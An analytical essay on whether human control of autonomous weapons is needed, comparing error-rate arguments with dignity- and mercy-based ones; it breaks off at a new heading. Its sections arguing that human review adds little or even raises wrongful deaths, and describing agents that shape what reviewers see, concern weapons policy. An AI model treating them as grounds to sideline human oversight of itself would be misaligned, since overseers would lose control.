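# Why Require Human Control of Lethal Force? Intrinsic and Instrumental Justifications

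## Two kinds of reason for requiring human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the discussion has been about a proposal that a human must keep control over any decision to kill. Its supporters include the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. In August 2026 they renewed their call for bans and restrictions. Their joint statement, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

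Supporters of human control disagree about why it is needed. Some expect it to lead to fewer wrongful deaths. This is an instrumental justification, because it depends on the results of control. Others give an intrinsic justification, holding that a human decision to kill matters even if it leads to no better results. Both groups can sign the same treaty today, but they would disagree about a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

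### Autonomous weapons

The definition above follows the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which also explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, which need not use artificial intelligence, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or weight. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know which object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

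A landmine therefore qualifies, since its sensor is a pressure plate and its target profile is anything heavy enough to trigger it. Defensive guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which shoot down incoming missiles, are further along the spectrum, followed by some loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike. The far end would be a machine that moves through an inhabited place and, unlike a mine, selects which of the people there to kill.

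Apart from mines, autonomous weapons aimed at people mostly do not exist yet. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) still adds "if developed" when it mentions them. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use today's systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in.

Not everyone accepts such a broad definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and attribute it to both the US Department of Defense and campaigners against the weapons. They contrast it with a more demanding view. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*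 (2016), takes a position between the two. He counts a weapon as autonomous only if it is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He intends this condition to distinguish autonomous weapons from Phalanx.

The wide definition has the advantage of not settling by wording alone whether autonomous weapons exist or whether anyone can control them. Its disadvantage is that someone who objects to autonomous weapons as such has to say whether the objection covers a gun that shoots at missiles, and if not, why not.

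### What human control can mean

Human control means enough human judgement over a weapon's use that a person, not the machine, decides to use force. A person can supply that judgement at different points. An operator can approve each strike, as an armed drone's crew does, or supervise a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself and veto any attack that looks wrong. A commander can instead set limits before activation on the type of target, the area, the duration, and whether the weapon may operate near civilians.

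The usual labels for human control are "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", but some weapons are hard to classify. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, classifies a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area as out of the loop because the gun both selects and engages targets. The gun could arguably count as supervised, since the commander can turn it off. The entry adds that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, may allow for human control, but that no human can monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine.

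Christof Heyns was a South African human rights lawyer who served as the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He wrote in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that a power to override counts as control only if a person has time to use it.

Limits set in advance can provide substantial control, though they look like the weakest form of it. A commander who sends a weapon into an area with no civilians has already separated civilian from military by choosing the place. Heyns also imagines an enemy commander in a building full of civilians, which an air strike would flatten. A weapon that could enter, find him and attack only him would spare the others. Heyns thinks such a weapon could remain under human control because a person named the target, the space is confined and the strike follows soon after launch.

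So a weapon can be autonomous on the wide definition and still be under human control. Requiring human control rules out what Heyns calls full autonomy, but it does not by itself ban autonomous weapons. Where full autonomy begins is unsettled, and Heyns concedes "great uncertainty" about what "meaningful human control" means, though diplomats and campaigners use that phrase most often.

### The rules any weapon must meet

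International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, supplies the standard for judging whether an attack went wrong. The rule of distinction says that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. (A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses this protection for as long as that lasts.)

The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It therefore allows some civilian deaths, and someone has to judge how many would be excessive.

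Fighters who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, also must not be attacked. Their status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon to surrender and another who is about to shoulder one, two movements that could look much the same in sensor readings.

### "Can they do it?" and "Should they do it?"

In 2017, Heyns expressed this divide as two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether machines can follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. He does not demand perfection, because people's own compliance is poor. He compares machines with people in the same situation, and imagines experts trying to tell from the outcomes of attacks which ones machines carried out. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines that pass such a test ought to have the power of life and death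 over anyone.

The first question is about civilians and others whom the law protects. The second also covers soldiers whom the law allows an enemy to kill. Heyns thinks, largely on grounds of dignity, that even when a missile hits the right man, it matters whether a person or an algorithm decided to launch it at him.

People who ask only the first question have what he calls a pragmatic objection, and they must drop it if the machines become good enough. People who also answer no to the second have a principled objection. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, between objections based on the limits of technology and objections that are independent of technology. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), adds that objections based on the limits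 of technology vary with the setting as well as over time. A machine that nobody could trust to pick out fighters in a crowded city might be good enough to defend a ship against enemy aircraft.

### Three contrasts

Why a reason counts, whether it could lapse, and how strong it is are separate matters. Heyns's two questions therefore do not imply that reasons about results are always temporary and open to trade-offs, or that reasons of principle are always permanent and override everything else.

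Robotic weapons let a government use force without risking its own troops, and Sparrow expects this to make war more likely. This worry is purely instrumental, because it rests on the death and destruction that more wars would cause. Better aim would not remove the worry and might even strengthen it, because a government that can promise few civilian deaths will find a war easier to defend at home. The ICRC accordingly lists easier violence, along with the loss of human dignity, among the objections that do not depend on technology. The list therefore includes an instrumental reason, although readers could easily take it for a list of intrinsic ones.

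A contingent objection is one that would disappear if the technology or the circumstances changed, so it matters which change would remove it. The worry that wars would become easier to start depends on politics rather than on the weapons' accuracy. It would lapse if governments went to war no more readily with machines than with soldiers. Sparrow also points out that this worry applies to remotely piloted drones, where a human approves every strike, so it is an awkward reason to require human control in particular.

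Intrinsic reasons can also stop applying. Sparrow argues, in part, that sending a robot to kill expresses disrespect for the enemy because people widely understand it that way, much as they understand the mutilation of a corpse. If that understanding changed, this part of his objection would no longer hold, even though it doesn't depend on the consequences of using robots.

The strength of a reason is a separate question from its kind. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto if it always counts but stronger reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend and stops on the way to help an injured stranger does the right thing, but still owes the friend an apology because the promise still counts. Similarly, a person might hold that every killing by a machine is wrong in one respect, because no human decided on it, and still accept the machine if it saved enough lives.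 An absolute constraint, by contrast, is a prohibition that no amount of good results can override. Heyns suggests both views. He describes the choice as a judgement that weighs dignity along with all the other benefits and drawbacks, but he also compares it with torture, which human rights law forbids even where it would save lives.

A legal rule's strictness does not indicate the moral reason for it. Heyns notes that a commander could conceivably use an anti-personnel landmine lawfully in a particular case, but that the risk of abuse is still high enough to justify a ban. Such a ban has no exceptions, even though it is justified entirely by its results.

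The word "intrinsic" also needs care. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) that moral philosophers treat two contrasts as one. The first is between things valued for their own sake and things valued as means to something else. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source, such as their relation to something else. Korsgaard held that something can be valuable for its own sake without having that value in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) collects examples. Korsgaard's is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people prize for its own sake because of the part it plays in their lives. Shelly Kagan's is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Its value comes from its history, since an identical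 pen from the same box would not matter in the same way, and people can value it without treating it as a means to anything.

A human decision to kill might matter for its own sake because of how it relates the person who kills to the person who dies, or a soldier to the state that gave the order. This could be true even if the decision has no worth when considered alone, as an event in somebody's head. Similarly, the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation might matter for its own sake because of its connection to that event. An intrinsic justification for human control can rest on such a relation, as long as it holds even if human control doesn't produce better results.

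An intrinsic reason need not be a claim about value. The encyclopedia suggests that when Immanuel Kant ascribed dignity to rational beings, he was concerned with how people ought to behave towards them, not with how much good they add to the world. Many intrinsic arguments about weapons are deontological in this sense, because they rest on the claim that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome.

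### The more accurate machine

With real weapons, these reasons are hard to separate. If a machine often mistakes farmers for fighters, people who care about results and people who care about dignity will both reject it, so observers can't tell which reason led someone to reject it.

Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills 1 civilian per 100 strikes, while human-controlled forces, at their best, wrongly kill 3. Both figures exclude the incidental deaths that proportionality allows. The numbers are hypothetical, and how well machines and soldiers actually perform is a separate, factual dispute. Over 1,000 strikes, the machine wrongly kills 10 civilians and the human-controlled forces wrongly kill 30.

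On these figures, the argument from fewer errors supports using the machine rather than requiring human control. The worry about easier wars remains, because the figures are rates per strike and don't measure how many strikes there will be. If having the machine led its owner to launch more than three times as many strikes, it would wrongly kill more civilians in total than the soldiers would have. Isolating the intrinsic reasons therefore requires holding the number of strikes fixed, along with the targets and the military gain. Any remaining case for human control must then justify two more wrongful civilian deaths per 100 strikes.

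Sparrow objects to reasoning from figures like these. Nobody could excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other forces typically kill three. He argues that the lower toll is decisive only for someone who thinks nothing matters except the number of civilian dead. His objection is fair against anyone who treats the comparison as proof that the machine is permissible, but the comparison is still useful for finding out what else a person thinks matters. Heyns ended his article with a case of this kind, in which fully autonomous weapons surpass human targeting and could save many lives, and he still said that no one should use them.

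## The argument from fewer errors and better compliance with the law of war

The most common instrumental justification for human control is that picking a lawful target requires judgement of context, which machines lack. On this view, a human must decide because otherwise more civilians will die.

Support for the first step comes mostly from cases where appearances mislead. Sparrow points out that in many places now at war men carry guns as a matter of honour, so carrying one doesn't make a man a combatant. A decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on. A badly wounded soldier who has lost his comrades may look to a sensor like a soldier lying in ambush. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because how many civilian deaths are permissible depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether another weapon or another day would suffice, and what would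 happen if nobody attacked at all. In 2016, Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making such judgements without human-level general intelligence.

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate how well the law requires attackers to understand people. Human Rights Watch, for example, has argued that attackers must be able to read people's intentions. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller replies that an enemy in uniform is a lawful target anywhere, at any time, whatever he intends, so an attacker only has to recognise the uniform. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he adds that a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. He grants that some cases do need human judgement, such as two boys playing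 with toy guns.

This reply is strongest when the enemy is a regular army. It is weaker against insurgents who dress like civilians, and it doesn't help with proportionality, because a building's appearance doesn't show the military advantage of destroying it.

The second step looks weaker than it did in 2016. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic 2026) describes military agents built on large language models. A commander could tell such an agent in plain words that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and the agent would search camera and sensor data for clues and give a probable answer with its reasons. Davidovic's examples illustrate what these agents could do and are not test results, but they involve the kind of contextual inference that Sparrow thought was out of reach.

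### Arkin's reversal

Supporters of this argument also assume, often without saying so, that the human who decides has the judgement the machine lacks and keeps it under fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin denied this in his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He argued that soldiers often break the laws of war, and he was convinced that machines could do better, though not perfectly. If he is right, anyone who wants human control for the sake of compliance has a reason to let the machines decide.

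Arkin gave six reasons for his confidence. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can carry sensors that see through walls. It feels no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Robots that work alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes, and their presence might prevent some.

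Only some of these reasons count against human control. The operator of a remotely piloted drone is not in danger either, and can also wait before firing. Better sensors can serve a human operator, and an unarmed robot can also act as a witness. The philosopher Erich Riesen defends autonomous weapons in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, but accepts that the benefits of putting a machine at risk apply equally to remotely controlled vehicles. Arkin's remaining argument is that human involvement makes the decision worse, through emotion, bias or slowness.

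Arkin has also proposed software that blocks a weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies all the rules programmed into it. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies this idea to the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. If the hospital's coordinates had been loaded as a no-fire area, such a machine would not have fired on its own. But engineers could install the same software on a weapon that a human controls, so the example supports using the software more than it supports autonomy. Sparrow adds that such software does not help a machine identify what is in front of it.

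### The 2006 survey

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey of US troops in Iraq. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Office of the US Army Surgeon General commissioned it at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, and the survey team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006. The survey mainly covered mental health but, for the first time, also asked about battlefield ethics. Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, for the Associated Press, that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part and that officials had chosen the units that had seen the most combat.

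Troops said whether they agreed with statements and whether they had done certain things. The table combines figures from Arkin, Jelinek and the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
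| Would allow torture to gather important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said that they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives separate figures for the soldiers, of whom 13% had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. Only 44% of soldiers in that paper would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55%, which agrees with Jelinek's "a little more than half".

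The survey did not measure wrongful killing, so it gives no rate of wrongful deaths per strike, and it did not compare troops with machines. Several of its most alarming figures record opinions, not acts. Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, made this point about torture when the Pentagon released the results, saying that troops who had seen friends injured might have such thoughts but weren't acting on them. But people may hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey, so the true rates could be higher. Because of the choice of units, the results also don't describe the average soldier in Iraq, let alone elsewhere.

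They also do not describe what soldiers are capable of after better training. In the winter of 2007–08, one US division in Iraq trained its troops in battlefield ethics. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the troops' own leaders ran discussions prompted by clips from films such as *Platoon*. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who answered a survey before the training with 421 who answered one about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so changes in the fighting may explain part of the improvement, and some soldiers may just have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Even so, the results count against Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect trained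 soldiers to keep to the laws of war.

### Bias, fear and fatigue

Heller's case rests mainly on the errors made by soldiers who want to obey the law. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and doesn't give way to fear or anger, and that decades of psychological research show no such soldier exists. The biases he discusses include confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and anchoring (sticking too closely to a first estimate). A soldier who expects an ambush may therefore mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle. Fear and fatigue make such errors more likely, and Heller doubts that training can eliminate them, partly because no exercise can reproduce a realistic fear of death.

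Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist, replied in the same journal in 2025. They accept that soldiers are flawed but object that Heller compares real people with an ideal machine. Real systems learn from limited data, some of it synthetic, and can fail when conditions differ even slightly from those in training. Recognising people's actions, as opposed to objects, is especially hard for computer vision. They conclude that the promise that machines will behave better than soldiers is "an article of faith".

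Schwarz and Renic's most convincing criticism is of two accuracy figures that Heller cited, neither of which measures performance in combat. As evidence that machines recognise objects as well as people do, Heller cited a Chinese company, Malong Technologies, whose system sorted photographs of consumer products with 94.78% accuracy. As evidence that machines can tell real guns from fake ones, he cited a figure of nearly 95% for a security scanner called PatScan. Schwarz and Renic traced the first figure to company material and the second to a promotional video for the scanner, which is used to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

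In a 2025 rejoinder, Heller concedes that people should be sceptical of companies' claims, but argues that problems with data affect soldiers as well as machines. He reasons that no army can train its soldiers for every situation, and that a machine can practise in far more of them because it doesn't need to eat or sleep. Schwarz and Renic call a machine's errors a feature of how it works and not a mere malfunction, but Heller asks whether that difference matters "to a dead civilian".

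Marta Bo raises a further objection in another reply to Heller, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Heller quotes her as saying that comparing humans with machines is difficult without clear benchmarks for human decisions, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. He answers that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies have extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. But accurate shooting doesn't rule out targeting errors, since a soldier can hit the person he aimed at and still have chosen the wrong one. Heller has good evidence that people make mistakes in combat, but much weaker evidence that machines would make fewer.

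### Why the setting matters

The share of a detector's targets that are wrong depends on what it scans as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a detector tells armed people from unarmed people correctly 95% of the time, and an army uses it in a town square with 1,000 people, 20 of them armed. It flags 19 of the armed people and 49 of the 980 unarmed people, so most of the people it flags are unarmed. Now suppose a detector with the same accuracy scans 1,000 vessels, of which 980 are warships and 20 are merchant ships. It flags 931 warships and 1 merchant ship, so almost none of its targets are wrong.

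This supports Sparrow's point that telling lawful from unlawful targets is much easier in restricted settings. There are few civilians underwater or in air-to-air combat. Tanks and warships are also easier to identify because they have distinctive shapes and radar or heat signatures. Sparrow thinks machines might even be more reliable than people in such settings. The journalist Nic Fleming gives an early example, the Mark 24 Fido, a torpedo used from 1943 that homed in on German submarines by sound.

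Even at sea, a ship that has lost its guns or is sinking may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. Sparrow suggests that forces could carry beacons to signal surrender, which would be more practical for ships than for individuals. But a beacon would not show that a crew is too badly hurt to fight on.

Heller likewise expects machines to outperform soldiers first in the air and at sea, and thinks that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. Arkin's survey evidence is therefore awkward, because it concerns troops fighting insurgents among civilians in Iraq. Soldiers may well behave at their worst in such conditions, but machines also have the most trouble there telling insurgents from civilians.

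### The standard of comparison

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* requires only that a machine perform better than the average human soldier. Riesen requires it to match the average performance of human-controlled systems such as drones. This is a different test because a drone's crew is out of danger and may watch a target for hours. Amoroso and Tamburrini, two critics whom Heller quotes, describe the higher standard of a "competent and conscientious human soldier". The choice of standard can determine whether a machine passes. If average soldiers wrongly killed 5 civilians per 100 strikes and conscientious soldiers 3, a machine that wrongly killed 4 would meet the average-soldier standard but not the conscientious-soldier standard.

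Heyns also measured machines against human performance. He wrote, in a report that Heller cites, that if machines could comply with the law of war better than the human alternatives, "there could in fact be an obligation to use them". His word "alternatives" suggests that anyone who cares only about results should compare the machine with the soldiers who would otherwise carry out the strike. If a short course would make those soldiers much better, the machine should be compared with the soldiers after the course.

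Sparrow suggests that the standard should instead be perfection, because innocent lives are at stake. He remarks that killing two civilians for every ten combatants isn't excused by others killing three. He also argues that any soldier is able to refrain from deliberately shooting civilians, so a commander can fairly demand this of every soldier, even while predicting that some will fail. She cannot demand anything of a machine and can only predict how often it will go wrong.

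His comparison is not quite fair, though, because the soldier in his example kills civilians deliberately or negligently, whereas the errors that remain in a carefully tested machine are more like the honest mistakes of a careful soldier. An army that sends careful soldiers to fight can also predict that some of them will make such mistakes. If perfection meant no foreseeable mistakes, nobody could send soldiers either. Heller also quotes an earlier article on surrender in which Sparrow does use human performance as the standard, arguing that an army owes surrendering enemies no less when it sends a robot than when it sends a person.

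Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to what the affected civilians want. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. Sparrow replies that consent means little when the only alternative is a greater risk of death, and that any force the argument has comes from the lower number of deaths. That seems right, but the civilians' preference is still some evidence about which option is more dangerous for them.

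### Human review in current wars

By 2026 the US military was using language models in its operations. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, cites press coverage of the Pentagon's use of the AI company Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and of the use of Anthropic's AI in the campaign against Iran. Davidovic quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which plans to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.) Evidence that a military uses these models, or plans to, doesn't show how often they are right. Bo cites AI-enabled targeting in current conflicts, and the debates over its accuracy rates, as grounds for doubting that autonomous weapons are more accurate.

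Project Maven is a US programme that sifts large amounts of data and nominates targets for a person to approve. Schwarz and Renic quote a 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article in which users sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, which allows 45 seconds for each. They conclude that approval has itself become mechanical.

However, the figure measures speed, not how often reviewers correct the machine. Even a correction rate would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who accepts 79 targets out of 80 may be inattentive, or the machine may have been right 79 times. To find out, someone would have to independently check a sample of accepted and rejected targets, or put known false targets into an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject.

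If Schwarz and Renic are right about the reviewers, their point also weakens the instrumental justification for control as armies practise it, because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen prevents no deaths. ARI proposes that Congress set a minimum decision time for autonomous lethal engagements. That might help, though it would give up some of the speed that attracts armies to these weapons. Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something independent to examine. Davidovic argues that the agents she describes decide which sensors to use and which reports to trust, then present the human with a finished interpretation. A reviewer could study that interpretation for ten minutes without discovering what the agent had left out.

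The machine could instead refer a case to a human only when its confidence is low. Sparrow objects that a machine that cannot reliably judge a case also cannot reliably detect that the case is difficult. This seems too strong for simple perception, since a system can detect that an image is blurred without being able to identify what is in it. The objection is more persuasive for proportionality, where a machine might have high confidence because it has missed what makes the attack questionable.

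### When an overseer makes no difference

Human review can fail to save lives even when the reviewer is attentive. Suppose the more accurate machine selects 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrongly, and correctly rejects 500 others. A reviewer checks every decision and stops 5 of the 10 wrongful strikes, but also judges 1% of the rejections too cautious and orders those attacks. That adds 5 wrongful strikes, so the total is still 10, although some of the victims are different.

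More generally, let W be the number of wrongful strikes the machine would carry out and R the number of attacks it rightly refuses. If the overseer stops a share s of the wrongful strikes and overrules a share r of the correct refusals, review reduces wrongful strikes only when

s × W > r × R.

In the example, both sides equal 5. If the machine improved so that only 4 of its 1,000 strikes were wrongful, an overseer who still caught half of them would prevent 2. The overseer would cancel that benefit by overruling 2 of the 500 refusals, or 0.4%. As the machine improves, it takes fewer mistakes by the overseer to cancel the benefit of oversight.

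The result depends on the overseer being able to order attacks that the machine has blocked. An overseer who could only veto strikes would cut the total from 10 to 5. A veto can therefore save civilians even when the machine is more accurate overall, as long as people catch some of its mistakes. Arkin's design does let a human operator override a block on firing, which is the power that raises the total in this example.

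A veto also has drawbacks. The overseer will stop some lawful strikes, and an enemy who escapes may go on to kill people. Waiting for approval slows the weapon down and requires a communications link that the enemy may jam. Catching half the errors is also hard. An overseer who reviews 80 targets an hour, 1 in 100 of them wrongful, would see a wrongful target only about once every 75 minutes on average.

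If machines do become better than humans at judging targets, the instrumental justification no longer supports requiring a human to choose each one, and it may support forbidding humans from choosing. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Heller reads this as obliging a state to use an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if doing so would minimise civilian casualties.

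People would still have to decide where to use the machine. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. The state must show, for each kind of combat situation, that the machine complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. If no state can ever show this, he writes, he would happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

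## Mercy, refusal of orders and the effects on war as a whole

The comparison between the more accurate machine, with 1 wrongful death per 100 strikes, and the soldiers, with 3, covers only strikes that were carried out. It leaves out the lawful attacks that soldiers decide against, the orders they refuse, and the number of wars that governments start. Human control could affect all of these even if machines were more accurate.

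### Holding fire when the law permits an attack

According to Heyns, an attack in war has so far had to meet two requirements: it must be lawful, and a human being must judge it necessary and warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. If their makers set them to use all the force that the law allows, he expects them to kill people whom a soldier would have spared after concluding, "It's lawful, but it's awful".

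His example is the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler. On 20 December 1943 an American B-17 bomber was flying home from Bremen with its tail gunner dead and most of its guns not working. The crew had neither surrendered nor bailed out, so Stigler could lawfully have shot the bomber down. By his own account, he saw wounded men through the holes in the fuselage, held his fire and escorted them out to sea. He later compared them to men hanging from parachutes, whom his commander had forbidden him to shoot. The American pilot, Charlie Brown, reported at the time that a German fighter had let him go. But the details of the escort come from what Stigler said more than forty years later, and Brown remembered an encounter of only a minute or two.

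Such restraint may be uncommon. A Washington Times (2023) review of the historian Cathal Nolan's book *Mercy* describes the acts he collects as rare and quotes his view that pressure to conform overwhelms most soldiers' consciences.

But even a little restraint changes the comparison with the machine. Suppose the machine and the soldiers each get 100 chances to fire at someone they take for a lawful target, and each shot kills one person. The machine fires every time and kills 99 combatants and 1 civilian. The soldiers hold fire 5 times out of mercy. Their other 95 shots kill about 92 combatants and 3 civilians, which is about 7 fewer combatants and 2 more civilians than the machine kills. On these invented numbers, someone who counts all deaths equally would prefer the soldiers, while someone who thinks a civilian's death is at least four times as bad as a combatant's would prefer the machine.

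### The choice not to fire

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues from this possibility of restraint. A soldier can refuse an order to kill, whereas an autonomous weapon will attack once it has picked a target from the category in its instructions. In an earlier article, *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), he treats such weapons as carrying out their programmers' decisions. He objects that nobody can revise those decisions after launch in light of what the weapon finds.

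Modern weapons already make second thoughts difficult. During the Kosovo war, NATO crews bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. Leveringhaus answers that those crews still had to decide whether to release the bombs. He concedes, much as Heyns does, that an override is of little use if there is no time to use it. His argument therefore also counts against some weapons that armies have used for decades.

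Leveringhaus also accepts that enemy combatants have no moral claim against being killed. Sparing one, out of pity for instance, can still be the better thing to do, but the soldier doesn't owe it to him. Leveringhaus concludes that saving enough lives could justify giving up the human choice, so his reason for keeping that choice is pro tanto, meaning it can be outweighed.

Heller objects that anyone who counts the soldiers who show compassion must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. This is a good reply to someone who only compares merciful soldiers with merciless machines. In the test case, however, the 3 wrongful deaths caused by soldiers already include any civilians they kill out of hatred, so using those deaths to offset the soldiers' mercy would wrongly count them twice.

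### Is mercy worth its price?

In *No Right To Mercy*, Maciej Zając (2020) argues that mercy towards armed enemies often does more harm than good. In his view, the law of war already gives combatants what respect for their lives requires, by protecting them from needless killing and from any attack once they are hors de combat. An enemy who is still fighting has no right to more, and sparing him puts other people at risk.

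Zając illustrates the risk with the American Civil War general Ulysses Grant. As Confederate troops fled Richmond across a bridge, Grant chose not to turn his artillery on them, partly because he expected to capture them soon. Over the following week, those troops faced his men in some of the war's most desperate fighting, and he worried that the Confederates would escape and become guerrillas. Grant could at least estimate the danger and had the authority to impose it on his army, but a private usually has neither the information nor the authority to do so. Zając infers that when ordinary soldiers on the just side of a war spare enemies, the results are probably bad on average. He says soldiers on the unjust side should not be fighting at all.

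That last remark leaves out soldiers who fight in unjust wars, as Stigler did. Brown went on to complete his combat tour, which hurt Germany's war effort but is hardly a reason to wish that Stigler had fired. Two enemies can't both be in the right, so a treaty that binds every army has to take account of mercy shown by soldiers on the unjust side too.

Much of the danger that Zając associates with mercy also disappears when machines do the fighting. Grant's mercy endangered his own men, but an army of machines could spare an enemy without exposing any front-line soldier to him. Zając makes this point himself about child soldiers, a case he regards as a real difficulty. He cites Paul Scharre, whose small army unit was watching a village full of Taliban activity when a child of about six came to spy on them. The soldiers never treated shooting the child as an option. Zając suggests stricter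 instructions for machines in places where they may meet children or people forced to fight. The machines could try to capture them or use non-lethal weapons, and soldiers nearby could switch off the autonomous mode.

### "Programmed to Obey"

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, the international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky give a different defense of the choice not to fire. They assume for the sake of argument that machines follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, and they are mainly concerned with lawful attacks. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never require them to. A weapon that attacks every legitimate target it finds would, in effect, turn that permission into a requirement. They fear that armies would then always use all the force the law permits.

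Their examples come from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which collects stories of soldiers who didn't shoot enemies they caught bathing, smoking or half-dressed. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because he had come to shoot at Fascists, and a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature.

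Shany and Shereshevsky answer the claim that machines would obey the law better by pointing out that obedience isn't at issue in cases like Orwell's, where firing would also have been lawful. They also avoid Heller's objection about hatred, because they don't argue that soldiers' emotions make war less bloody overall. They value the ability to choose, even when someone exercises it on a whim, and call their argument non-instrumental. But they allow that it could give way if machines dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering. They name no threshold, so it's unclear whether a fall from 3 wrongful deaths to 1 would be enough.

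The argument needs repair because Shany and Shereshevsky say that an autonomous weapon fixes the outcome of an encounter in advance, while Heyns and Leveringhaus both object that such weapons are unpredictable. A man in the weapon's path may well survive because its sensors fail, but he has no opponent who could decide to let him live.

The other difficulty is that they require so little choice. They accept AI tools that recommend targets as long as the operator is formally free to refuse, even under heavy pressure to agree. By this standard, even a Project Maven user who approves 80 targets an hour exercises choice, though at that speed nobody is likely to notice a detail like the trousers that kept Orwell from shooting. For human control to spare people whom an army may lawfully kill, the operator must be able to see the person and have time to reconsider.

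### Could engineers build in refusal?

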